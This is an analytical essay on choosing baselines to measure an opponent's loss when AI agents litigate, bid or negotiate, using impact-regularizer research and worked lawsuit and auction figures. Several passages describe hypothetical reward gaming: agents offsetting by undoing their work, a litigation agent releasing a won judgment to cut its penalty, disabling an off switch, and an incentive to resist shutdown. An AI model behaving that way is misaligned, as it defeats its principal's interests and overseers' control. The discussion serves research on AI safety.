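# Choosing the baseline for an opponent's loss when an AI agent competes for someone

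## How a baseline turns a contest result into a measured loss

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. When an agent litigates, bids at auction or sets prices, someone else, called the opponent, often does worse because the principal does better. The opponent might be the other party to the suit, a rival bidder or a competing firm. A contest is a task in which the principal's success consists, wholly or partly, in an opponent's failure. Measuring how much the opponent lost through the agent's work requires comparing the opponent's actual result with the result under some other course of events, called the baseline. Two people who agree on every fact of a case can report very different losses because they chose different baselines.

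Litigation is the clearest example, and people already use AI in it. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that a Stanford University team found signs of AI-assisted writing in more than a third of 2026 civil suits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection cases. Some litigants use AI for much more than drafting. Legal Theory Blog's *Brown on Agentic AI and Pro Se Federal Litigation* (2026) carries the abstract of a case study by Matthew Brown, who defended himself, largely without a lawyer, against the US Securities and Exchange Commission. He used a network of commercial language models and specialised agents for research, drafting, discovery and deposition preparation. The court granted the Commission partial summary judgment on liability. We can't tell from that ruling whether the agents left the Commission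 worse off, because Brown might have done even worse without them.

### Contests and bargains

A lawsuit over a sum of money is a contest over a fixed stake, because one side's gain is the other's loss, apart from legal costs. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2019) make this assumption in *Standards of Proof and Civil Litigation*, where a winning plaintiff gains an amount J and the defendant loses the same J.

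A bargain is different, because each side can refuse it and will normally sign only if it expects to gain. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes AI agents that already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals for companies. In *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Loupia (2026) gives the example of a buyer's agent haggling with a seller's agent over a second-hand bicycle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bicycle is worth $200 to the seller and $300 to the buyer, and the buyer's agent gets it for $220. Compared with no sale, the seller is $20 better off, so the seller's loss is minus $20. If the buyer would have paid $250 when haggling in person, then against that baseline the seller lost $30. The sale benefits both parties, but they compete over how to divide the fixed $100 between their valuations. Loupia also reports that Anthropic,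 the developer of the Claude models, is consulting law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it launches its own negotiating agents.

### The penalty and its three parts

The idea of scoring an agent against a baseline comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying to maximise a numerical reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of the proposals. Slightly simplified, it is

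R(s) = r(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the state the world has reached, and r(s) is the reward the designer specified for the task. The rest is a penalty with three parts, each of which a designer can choose separately. The baseline b is the state to compare s with. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number. The penalty weight λ, which is zero or more, sets how much that number counts against success at the task.

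Armstrong and Levinstein proposed an early version in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), U = u − μR, where u is the AI's goal, R is its impact and μ is the weight on that impact. Their baseline was the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. To make that world well defined, they imagined the start signal passing through a wire with a tiny chance of interruption. One way they suggested to measure the deviation was to compare the two worlds on millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.

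Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the baseline from the deviation measure and traced particular kinds of bad behaviour to one or the other. They showed, for instance, why the starting state is a poor baseline. In their simulated sushi restaurant, an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it, because the meal would count as a change even though the agent didn't cause it. The same objection applies in contests, since an opponent's position also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured deviation by how far an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, and compared acting with not acting at each time step.

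The weight is hard to set. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a designer who starts with a very large weight and lowers it gradually may go in one step from an AI that does nothing to one that does something dangerous. In the small simulated worlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ends the episode and every other opportunity. The net reward for success is therefore 1 − λ, where λ is the weight, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes its task.

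All this work was about side effects. The standard example is a robot that crosses a room and breaks a vase in the shortest path. The designer did not want the vase broken, and the robot could have gone around it with only a small delay. Krakovna and colleagues added a second example, an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette. They relied on the penalty's weight to make the penalty exceed the small gain from the shortcut but not the large gain from the omelette.

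An opponent's loss in a contest is more like the eggs than the vase. It is the intended effect, and a plaintiff can't collect a judgment unless the defendant pays it. But an opponent, unlike an egg, has interests, so there is still reason to measure the loss. The meaning of λ also changes. Turner and colleagues read it loosely as the designer's doubt about whether the reward captures what was wanted. When d is an opponent's loss in dollars, the designer may have no such doubt, and λ is the weight given to a dollar lost by the opponent relative to a dollar won by the principal.

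One remedy in Armstrong and Levinstein was to exempt the desired result from the penalty. Suppose an AI gives stock advice, and a year later its owner, now ten times richer, announces that the advice was good. The penalty is then based on comparing this world with one in which the owner made the same announcement but the AI was never on. In a lawsuit, this would mean comparing a win by the agent with a win by other means. The opponent pays the judgment in both worlds, so the penalty would cover only what else the agent did, such as leaking the opponent's private papers. Isolating those effects is useful, but the comparison misses any increase in the chance of winning, which an opponent would probably mind most.

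### Measured loss

For contests a simpler deviation measure will do. Let V be the opponent's expected result, in money. Then

measured loss = V(baseline) − V(actual)

where V(actual) is the opponent's expected result given how the agent really behaved. Krakovna and colleagues describe a whole family of deviation measures that add up differences in value between the baseline state and the actual state. Measured loss is the member of that family with a single source of value, the opponent's expected result, and with the sign of the difference left alone.

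The measured loss can be negative, and measures differ in how they treat that. Suppose the usual lawyer would have won a suit over $100,000 half the time and the agent wins 40% of the time. The opponent expects to keep $60,000 instead of $50,000, so the measured loss is minus $10,000. A measure that counts only decreases would put this at zero, while one that counts absolute change, as Turner and colleagues' does, would put it at $10,000 and penalise the agent for leaving the opponent better off. They had a good reason to count increases, since an agent that escapes being switched off also increases what it can achieve, but that reason doesn't apply when the quantity is someone else's money.

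V is an expectation because verdicts are partly luck. Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate the general point with a very close election whose result depended on the breakfast an AI made for one voter. They argue that the AI should not count as having had a high impact, because nobody could have predicted the effect.

Another difficulty is that nobody observes V(baseline). *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) therefore lists a world model, which predicts what each course of events would bring, as a component of the problem alongside the baseline and the measure of impact.

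Five baselines are in serious contention for contests:

- The inaction baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start.
- The stepwise baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing in place of its latest action; Turner and colleagues introduced it to prevent offsetting, in which an agent collects its reward and then undoes its own work to get back to the baseline.
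- The otherwise-achieved baseline is what would have happened had the principal pursued the same contest by its ordinary means, without this agent.
- The fair-play baseline is what would have happened had the agent competed as hard as the rules allow and no harder.
- The entitlement baseline is the result that the opponent had a right to, whatever anyone did.

The first four baselines describe conduct, and the opponent's result follows from that conduct. This is similar to counterfactual accounts of harm, which compare a person's condition with what it would otherwise have been. The entitlement baseline specifies the opponent's result directly.

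### A lawsuit in numbers

A worked illustration, with invented figures, shows how far apart the answers can lie. The principal sues the opponent for 100, in thousands of dollars. The chance that the principal wins is

p = x / (x + y)

where x is the principal's effective effort and y the opponent's. Effective effort means what the work achieves in court, so a tireless agent can supply a great deal of it cheaply. The formula goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, and *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) calls his model arguably the most popular one for winner-take-all contests.

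The principal's usual lawyer supplies x = 25 against y = 25 and wins half the time. Guerra and colleagues use a more general formula, X^α / (X^α + θY^α), in which α is the effectiveness of legal spending and θ combines the merits of the case with the standard of proof. When α and θ both equal 1, this formula reduces to x/(x + y). If each side then chooses the spending that gives it the best payoff given the other's spending, each spends a quarter of the stake of 100, which is the 25 used here.

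The AI agent supplies the equivalent of 75. The opponent's effort stays at 25.

| Course of events | Principal's effort | Chance that the principal wins | What the opponent expects to keep (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| The usual lawyer litigates | 25 | 50% | 50 |
| The AI agent litigates | 75 | 75% | 25 |

The measured loss is 100 − 25 = 75 against the inaction baseline and 50 − 25 = 25 against the otherwise-achieved baseline. The agent, the evidence and the odds of the verdict are the same in both calculations. The results differ by 50 because the inaction baseline also attributes to the agent the amount that the usual lawyer would have been expected to win anyway.

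The figures are averages over many such trials. If the agent wins, the opponent keeps nothing, which is a loss of 100 relative to inaction or 50 relative to the usual lawyer. If the agent fails, the opponent keeps everything, and the losses are 0 and minus 50. Weighting these outcomes by 75% and 25% again gives average losses of 75 and 25.

Little changes if the principal is the defendant. In the model of Guerra and colleagues, a defendant who does not contest the case pays the full amount by default judgment, so a principal who does nothing still wins 0%.

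V counts the stake but leaves out the opponent's legal costs. Suppose those costs are 25 whenever there is a suit. Including them leaves the loss against the usual lawyer at 25, because the opponent pays them either way, but raises the loss against inaction from 75 to 100, because a defendant whom nobody sues needs no lawyer. The illustration also assumes that the parties go to trial, although legal costs give them a reason to settle. With the usual lawyer, and with effort costing its face value, the principal expects to net 50 − 25 = 25 from a trial and the opponent expects to pay 50 + 25 = 75, so any settlement between 25 and 75 leaves both better off.

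It also assumes that the opponent does not react. In the model, an opponent who expected an effort of 75 would cut its own to about 12, because any more would raise its chance of winning too little to be worthwhile. The principal would then win about 87% of the time.

The formula does not specify who is in the right. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, make success depend on both the defendant's true degree of fault and each side's effort, and θ can similarly account for the merits of the case here. If the principal's case is weak enough that θ = 3, the agent wins only half the time and the usual lawyer a quarter of the time. The measured loss is then 50 against inaction and still 25 against the usual lawyer.

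No one knows whether this is the right formula for courts, either. Chen and Rodrigues-Neto (2022), in *The interaction of emotions and cost-shifting rules in civil litigation*, call contest theory the standard tool for modelling litigation, but caution that it is hard to establish which version is closest to reality, partly because the decision to sue or settle determines which cases reach court. The gap between 75 and 25 does not depend on the formula, because any account of the case in which the principal wins 0%, 50% and 75% of the time under the three courses of events will produce it.

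### Uses of the figure

A developer might use measured loss as a penalty in training. The agent's score is then the principal's expected winnings minus λ times the measured loss. With λ at 0.5, the agent in the illustration scores 75 − 37.5 = 37.5 against inaction and 75 − 12.5 = 62.5 against the usual lawyer. (A lower score does not by itself mean gentler litigation.)

A principal or regulator might instead cap the permitted loss. If the cap is 50, the agent's conduct violates it under the inaction baseline but is well within it under the otherwise-achieved baseline.

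The figure can also go into a report to an overseer, whoever is responsible for reviewing what the agent did. It can mislead the overseer if the report omits the baseline. Suppose one agent wins 60% of such suits and its developer reports a loss of 60, measured against inaction. A second agent wins 75%, and its developer reports a loss of 25, measured against the usual lawyer. An overseer who sees only the two losses will conclude that the first agent is more than twice as hard on opponents, when it is actually less hard on them.

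## Comparing with an agent that never competes

The inaction baseline starts from the world as it was when the agent began work and assumes that the agent then does nothing through the end of the contest. The opponent's loss is the opponent's expected result under that assumption, V(inaction), minus V(actual).

Anything that would have happened to the opponent anyway appears in both terms and cancels. Suppose a rival firm earned 100 last year, a recession would have cut this to 75 whatever the agent did, and the agent's selling brings it down to 60. The measured loss is 15 (75 − 60). A comparison with last year would give a loss of 40, which includes the 25 caused by the recession.

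This is why researchers who study side effects adopted the baseline. It has an odd consequence in a contest, because a competitor who does nothing loses.

### What doing nothing brings about

If a claimant's agent never files a suit, the defendant keeps the money. If the agent takes over a suit that someone else filed and then neglects it, the result is much the same. In the US federal courts, *Rule 41. Dismissal of Actions* lets the defendant ask for dismissal when the plaintiff fails to pursue the case. Such a dismissal normally counts as a decision on the merits, so the claimant ordinarily can't bring the claim again.

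A defendant who does not respond to a claim suffers a default judgment. According to *Default and Default Judgment Practices in the District Courts* (Lee and Cantone, 2024), the claimant first shows by affidavit that the defendant has failed to answer, and the clerk of the court records a default. The claimant then asks for judgment. If the claim is for a definite sum, Rule 55 (reprinted in *Title VII. Judgment (Rules 54-63)*, Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026) requires the clerk to enter judgment for the full amount plus costs. Otherwise, the claimant has to apply to the court.

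If the agent never competes, the rival wins the auction or, in a market, keeps its customers. This baseline makes the principal's defeat the neutral outcome, so any better result for the principal counts as a loss to the opponent.

For a lawsuit over a fixed stake S, let p be the principal's chance of winning. An idle claimant leaves the opponent with S, and an active one leaves it with (1 − p)S on average. The measured loss is

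S − (1 − p)S = pS

When the principal is the defendant, the opponent wins S by default judgment if the principal does nothing, and expects (1 − p)S if the principal contests the suit. The measured loss is again pS. In a suit over $100,000, each percentage point of the principal's chance of winning counts as a $1,000 loss to the opponent, whether the principal is suing or being sued.

This baseline can give perverse results. Suppose a debt collector sues the wrong person for $10,000, both sides use AI agents, and the defendant's agent has a 90% chance of winning. The measured loss from the defendant's agent is $9,000, because the collector would otherwise have won the full sum by default and now expects only $1,000. The measured loss from the collector's agent is $1,000, because it creates a 10% chance that the defendant loses $10,000. By this measure, the agent resisting a baseless claim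 does nine times as much damage as the agent pressing it. The two losses always add up to the stake when both sides have agents and a side that doesn't compete loses everything.

The formula also means that the figure adds very little to a win rate. If a developer reports that its agent wins 75% of its $100,000 lawsuits, readers can already calculate that opponents lose $75,000 on average compared with inaction.

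A default judgment doesn't always give the claimant everything they demanded, though. If the sum is not definite, the court may hold a hearing to work out the damages, and it can't award more than the claimant asked for. Suppose a claimant demands 100 but could prove damages of only 60. If the defendant does nothing, the claimant gets 60. If the defendant's agent wins half of such cases and the court awards 60 in the rest, the claimant's measured loss is 60 − 30 = 30, not the 50 that the simple formula would give. The court can also set a default judgment aside for reasons such as excusable neglect, usually within a year. Against the US government, a claimant has to produce evidence that satisfies the court even if nobody defends the case.

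Practice also varies between federal districts. Lee and Cantone found that in 34 districts a judge decides every request for a default judgment, and that in another 18 the clerk's office almost never enters one. An estimate of V(inaction) for a real suit should allow for all this, although the full stake is probably close enough for an ordinary unpaid debt.

### Idle or never deployed

So far, "doing nothing" has meant that the agent is deployed but idle. Researchers also use the phrase for a world in which nobody deployed the agent, and often conflate the two. Armstrong and Levinstein mean an AI that is never turned on. Krakovna and colleagues mention that definition but use a policy of choosing a "do nothing" action at every step. Naiff and Goel mention both, and suggest an empty string as an example of an output that does nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out in a footnote that the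 definitions differ slightly, because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes a world with no agent from one with an agent that does nothing. The world without an agent has its own transition probabilities, separate from the effects of anything the agent might do, and human activity continues in it. In the paper's worked example, a point moves on a 48-by-48 grid, with one location that people want it to be near and another that they want it to avoid. With no agent deployed, people move the point towards the good location on four steps out of five. The expected value of that future is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the point already being in a good place and 3.7 from what people go on to do. A deployed agent that always stayed put would therefore produce only 4.1, a little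 over half the value with no agent.

The gap can be just as wide in a lawsuit, because people don't usually leave lawsuits unattended. Suppose a principal assigns its defence to an agent and the agent files nothing. The principal believes the agent is handling the case, hires nobody else, and suffers a default judgment. If the agent had never been deployed, the principal would probably have called its usual lawyer, so the "never deployed" baseline is the same as the otherwise-achieved baseline here. In the lawsuit of the previous section, where the principal is the claimant, the agent's measured loss is 75 if the alternative is an idle agent and 25 if it is the usual lawyer.

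Armstrong and Levinstein encountered a version of this problem. They observed that if the start signal failed, people would likely try to turn the AI on again, so the world without the AI was not stable. Elsewhere in the paper, they imagined a stand-in, such as a human or a chatbot, that would send a message if the AI stayed off, so that the existence of a message would not by itself reveal that the AI was on. In a lawsuit, the natural stand-in is the usual lawyer.

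The two readings give the same baseline when nobody would have competed in the agent's place. For example, a tenant who can't afford a lawyer and would have ignored the summons loses by default under both readings.

An idle-agent baseline and a no-agent baseline can also differ because the agent's presence alone can change how opponents act. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid, a rival who sees three registered bidders has reason to bid closer to its true value than one who sees two, even if the third never bids. A defendant who hears that the claimant has engaged a tireless litigation agent may settle before the agent has done anything. These effects count as losses if the baseline is a world without the agent, but not if it is an idle agent, because that baseline already includes them.

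Since the choice of baseline can triple the reported figure, the parties should make it before they know the result. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) does this in a scheme that charges operators for the side effects of their agents' actions. The charge depends on a comparison with a null action, which the contract fixes. The operator therefore can't wait to see the charge and then switch to whichever null action makes its agent look most harmless.

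From here on, the inaction baseline means an agent that is present and idle.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent safe conduct, and that inaction often isn't safe. A cleaning robot can stop without harming anyone, but a car that stops steering on a highway will probably crash. Inaction can be unsafe from the start if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

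An agent that takes over a pending lawsuit is in the same position, because the deadlines are already running. But if it lets them pass, the principal is harmed and the opponent gains. Inaction is therefore a bad fallback for an agent that is unsure what to do, and a lawyer who missed a deadline could hardly defend himself by saying he had done nothing. As a baseline for measuring the opponent's loss, inaction is merely very favorable to the opponent.

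*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) answers the worry about safety by saying that the baseline should represent what happens by default and need not be safe or effective. If the default outcome is bad, it doesn't count as a side effect, because the agent did not cause it. This seems right for a robot that finds a vase already falling, but less convincing for an agent whose whole assignment is to prevent the default outcome.

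The inaction baseline can also hide harm when doing nothing would be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If doing nothing means a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The same can happen in a contest when the opponent depends on the principal. Suppose a supplier will lose 100 if its contract lapses on Friday, and the principal's agent renews the contract on terms that cost the supplier 90. An idle agent would have let the contract lapse, so the measured loss is −100 − (−90) = −10, and the agent appears to have done the supplier a favour. The inaction baseline therefore exaggerates the opponent's loss when the opponent does well out of the agent's idleness, and understates it when the opponent needs the agent to act.

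According to Lindner and colleagues, another difficulty arises in environments that react strongly to ordinary actions. With a substantial penalty weight λ the agent does nothing, and with a small one it may cause real damage. They add that the problem is less serious if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have large effects. It remains serious in contests, because ordinary competent work is supposed to change the opponent's result. In a lawsuit over a fixed stake S, the agent's score is pS − λpS, or (1 − λ)pS, so if λ is above 1 the agent scores best by losing.

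The comparison should also hold luck fixed. In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues discuss a person who walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. They want the agent's conduct compared with what this person was going to do on this occasion, not with an average over all the possibilities. The same applies to an opponent with a one-in-ten chance of going bankrupt during the suit for unrelated reasons. If a defendant would otherwise keep 100, its average result under inaction is 90. If the bankruptcy happens, comparing with that average would attribute to the agent a loss of 90 that it did not cause. The right comparison assumes the bankruptcy whether or not the agent acts. A researcher can do this easily in a simulation by rerunning the same random events without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to do it anywhere else.

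### Winning and then giving it back

Offsetting is the fault that experiments have shown most clearly. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world with a conveyor belt that carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end. Rescuing the vase earns the agent 50 points, and each episode runs for 20 steps, which leaves time after the rescue. The agent is meant to move the vase and then stay put. But under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalised for it at every remaining step. The agent can end the penalty and still keep the 50 by putting the vase back on the belt.

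The researchers trained simple learning agents for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best for each design. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is offsetting, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Agents mostly put the vase back when the penalty combined the inaction baseline with a measure that treats a state as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there. With two of the three such measures, agents scored 0 even at the best weight. Turner and colleagues found the same with agents that planned ahead using a perfect model of the grid.

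Victoria Krakovna explained the mechanism on the podcast AXRP. After the agent rescues the vase, breaking it would take a few steps, whereas in the baseline the vase is already broken. A state with a broken vase is therefore slightly harder to reach than in the baseline, and that small difference is enough to make the agent break the vase it rescued.

Some designs avoided this problem. If the measure ignored delay and counted only lost options, taking the vase off the belt incurred no penalty, because the agent could always put it back. Measuring the opponent's loss doesn't avoid it, because a dollar the opponent has lost counts as lost even if the agent could return it tomorrow.

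These experiments did not include lawsuits, so this example is an inference. Suppose a developer gives an agent a reward of 100 on the day it wins a judgment for 100, then subtracts 5% of the opponent's measured loss at the end of each month for a year. If the principal keeps the judgment, the agent's total is 100 − 12 × 5 = 40. If the agent releases the opponent from the judgment just after the first deduction, its total is 100 − 5 = 95. The agent therefore gets more reward by winning the judgment and then giving it up, which leaves the principal with nothing.

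In US federal courts, a litigant who wins usually has time to give up the judgment before it can be enforced. The federal rules suspend enforcement for 30 days after a judgment, unless the court orders otherwise, and a court may relieve the loser of a judgment that the winner has released. A bidding agent could similarly give up its win by reselling the item to the rival at cost.

The incentive arises because the agent receives its reward on the day of the verdict, while the penalty continues after that. If the developer instead calculates one score at the end of the year, from what the principal and the opponent then hold, returning the money lowers both the reward and the penalty, and for any λ below 1 the agent scores higher by keeping the money. It is also uncertain whether an agent built on a language model would pursue its score so literally.

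Krakovna came to regard the vase problem as a fault in the reward. She recalled on AXRP that in the first version of the environment, the agent repeatedly put the vase on and off the belt, until she changed the layout so that it could not catch up with the vase. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues fix the problem by rewarding every state in which the task is complete. In the lawsuit, the developer would reward the agent with 100/12, about 8.3, for each month that the principal still holds the judgment. Giving the judgment back would then save 5 a month but forfeit 8.3.

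Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other harm, and that many tasks have no clear moment of completion. They also warn that an agent that keeps earning reward after its task is done has a reason to resist being switched off. This last problem seems the most serious for a litigation agent, which would otherwise have no reason to keep running after the case ended.

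A rule against all offsetting would go too far. The 2020 paper describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase, so it ought to close the door behind it. Lindner and colleagues say that an agent should undo effects that are only a means to its task and leave alone effects that are the point of the task. Suppose a claimant's agent gets a court order freezing the opponent's bank account during the suit, which costs the opponent 2 a month. The agent should undo the order, which is only a means to winning the judgment, but leave the judgment in place. The inaction baseline gives it a reason to undo both.

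Reversing a change later can itself do harm because, as Naiff and Goel observe, other people may have relied on the change when making decisions. An opponent that sold a building to pay the judgment gets its money back but not the building, and a principal that spent the money on wages has to raise it again to repay the opponent.

Researchers have not settled on a baseline. The 2020 paper returned to the inaction baseline so that agents would still have a reason to clean up after themselves, while *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejected it for the stepwise baseline.

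### What a competitor's presence costs the others

For all these faults, there is a real question to which the inaction baseline is the right answer, namely what it cost the others that the principal competed at all. One well-known kind of auction puts a price on exactly that. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, bidders state what the items are worth to them, and the items go wherever their total value is highest. Each bidder then pays

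(total value the others would get without this bidder) − (total value the others get with this bidder)

With a single item, this is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the principal values the item at 100, the rival at 80 and a third bidder at 60, and the seller has no use for it. Without the principal, the rival would win and the others would get a total value of 80 from the item. They get none when the principal takes part, so the principal pays 80 − 0 = 80.

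| | Gain without the principal | Gain with the principal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 0 | 100 − 80 = 20 | +20 |
| Rival | 80 − 60 = 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Third bidder | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seller | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Total | 80 | 100 | +20 |

The rival's measured loss is 20, and the seller receives 20 more. The principal's payment of 80 covers what the others lose because the principal competes: the 20 the rival would have gained and the 60 the rival would have paid the seller. The others as a group are therefore as well off as they would have been without the principal, but the rival is worse off because the whole payment goes to the seller.

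The rule also makes it best for each bidder to bid what the item is worth to it. The principal's bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays. If it bids above its value of 100, it may win and pay more than 100, and if it bids below 100, it may lose an item it could have bought at a profit. For the same reason, the rival should bid 80 whether or not the principal takes part. This removes the difficulty about presence, because everybody else bids the same whether a bidder is idle or absent.

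Economists call the rival's loss a pecuniary externality, an effect on third parties that works only through prices. The principal's demand raised the price from 60 to 80, and at 80 the rival no longer gains anything by buying. The seller gained what the rival lost through the higher price, so the loss is a transfer. When factory smoke ruins a neighbour's laundry, the loss is waste, because nobody else ends up with clean laundry.

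In the table the total even rises by 20, because the item goes to the bidder who values it most. A penalty on the rival's loss would work against this. The principal has already paid for displacing the rival, and if λ were above 1, the agent would stay out and leave the item with someone who values it less. But this argument assumes that only the total matters. Someone who cares how the gains are divided may still mind that the rival lost 20, particularly if the rival is poor and the seller rich. The argument is also weaker where firms can set prices, because a rival firm's lost profits are then more complicated to assess.

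A lawsuit mixes transfer and waste. Of the 100 that the opponent in the earlier illustration loses against inaction once its legal costs count, 75 passes to the principal as expected winnings, and 25 pays for legal work that nobody would have needed without the suit. (The work may still be worth its cost if it helps the court reach the right decision.)

The auction's pricing rule doesn't carry over to lawsuits. It leaves the auction winner with a profit only because the item is worth more to the winner than to the runner-up. In a lawsuit, a stake of 100 in cash is worth 100 to either side, so a claimant who had to pay for the defendant's loss would hand over everything it won and have no financial reason to sue. A court awards money because it finds that one side has a right to it, and the inaction baseline doesn't account for that right.

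Even in the auction, measuring the rival's loss against this baseline reveals little about how the agent won. Suppose the agent cuts the rival's internet connection and then outbids the third bidder. It gets the item for 60, and the principal gains 40 instead of 20, at the seller's expense. The rival's measured loss is still 20, the same as if the agent had won by bidding more.

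## Comparing with doing nothing at each step

Under the inaction baseline, an agent that wins a judgment can get a penalty for it every month, because the defendant would still have the money if the agent had never acted. The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent gets one penalty, when it wins the judgment. A month later, doing nothing leaves the judgment in place, so keeping it adds no penalty.

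Turner and colleagues gave two reasons for this design: it avoids penalising one action many times, and it never penalises an agent that does nothing. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna and colleagues add that the agent receives the penalty for a change at the same time as the reward for it, which removes the incentive for offsetting. Their conveyor-belt experiment supports this. Many agents under the inaction baseline put the rescued vase back on the belt, but agents under the stepwise baseline left it off with every deviation measure tested.

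Krakovna said on AXRP that doing nothing is usually well defined in a toy environment and much less so in the real world. The stepwise baseline adds to the difficulty because someone has to decide what counts as one step. For a litigation agent, a step could be a keystroke, a filing or a month's work.

### Predicting delayed effects

The simplest stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. In the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later, the vase is still in the air and intact. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for breaking it. Most of the harm a lawsuit does to an opponent is also delayed, and the defendant has as much money on the day an agent files a complaint as on the day before.

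The usual solution is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designer compares a rollout from the state after the action with one from the state that doing nothing would have produced. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go.

Rollouts can greatly change the measured effect of an action. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that shuts down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Its penalty is based on how well it could pursue the goal of staying on. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step. A comparison that assumes it would do so gives an effect of only 1 for disabling the switch immediately. If the comparison instead uses a rollout in which the agent continues to do nothing, the agent shuts down and the effect becomes 1/(1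 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the number by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. With the γ of 0.996 used in their experiments, the effect is 250. Their agent that learned without a model of its environment, and so had no rollouts, failed the test based on this case.

A rollout also has to extend far enough ahead. Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later time step, which misses whatever happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over all later steps, so a loss that begins two steps from now and persists counts for γ² of its full size, or 81% if γ is 0.9. A 30-day rollout would show almost no loss from a complaint that will reach trial in a year.

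The prediction should also include other people's reactions. An early comment on *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* warned that an agent that isn't penalized for human reactions has a reason to achieve its goals by prompting them. For example, a litigation agent might tell the opponent's bank that the opponent is about to lose, so that the bank calls in the opponent's loans.

### Adding up the steps

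Let W(s) be the opponent's expected result if the agent does nothing from state s onward. The measured loss from one action, or its charge for short, is

charge = W(before the action) − W(after the action)

Write W₀ for the value at the start, W₁ for the value after the first action, and so on up to Wₙ at the end. If nothing unexpected happens between actions, the charges add up to

(W₀ − W₁) + (W₁ − W₂) + … + (Wₙ₋₁ − Wₙ) = W₀ − Wₙ

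because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. W₀ is the opponent's expected result if the agent never acts, which is V(inaction). Wₙ is V(actual), since the contest is over and the agent has nothing left to do. The total is therefore exactly the loss that the inaction baseline gives.

Defeat is still the neutral outcome for the whole contest. In the lawsuit from the first section, the per-step charges add up to 75 whether the agent makes three filings or three hundred. An agent that defends someone against a baseless $10,000 claim still causes the claimant a measured loss of $9,000, now spread across the steps.

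Unexpected events between actions have little effect on the result. Suppose the defendant's main witness dies between two of the agent's filings. W falls after one charge and before the next, so neither charge includes the drop. Comparing the final result with a forecast made at the start would instead attribute the drop to the agent. If the forecasts are unbiased, the surprises average out to zero, and over many cases the average total still equals the average loss under the inaction baseline.

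Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, proved a similar result for a penalty on changes in the distance from a baseline. The total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. Naiff and Goel write the penalty at each step as the new distance multiplied by the discount factor γ, minus the old distance. Including γ makes the terms cancel even when the agent discounts later steps. Without it, an agent could lower its penalty by causing the same harm later.

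The algebra works for any default conduct, including conduct that would sometimes win. Marklund and colleagues describe a proposal by Kosoy in which an agent can hand the decision to a human at every time step, and the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. If W is calculated assuming that the usual lawyer takes over from state s, W starts at 50 in the lawsuit and ends at 25, so the charges add up to 25. Comparing at each step instead of at the start of the contest doesn't change the total, but changing the default conduct does.

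All this requires signed charges, which are negative when an action helps the opponent. Suppose W falls from 100 to 60, rises to 80 because the agent drops a weak claim, then falls to 25. The signed charges are 40, −20 and 55, which total 75. Counting only losses gives 40 + 55 = 95, and taking absolute values gives 40 + 20 + 55 = 115. If the agent's helpful actions raise the opponent's expected result by a total of G, counting only losses adds G to the signed total and taking absolute values adds 2G.

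These larger totals also depend on how someone divides the work into steps. If the agent drops the weak claim and presses the strong one in the same filing, W goes from 100 to 60 to 25, and all three methods give 75.

### An auction, bid by bid

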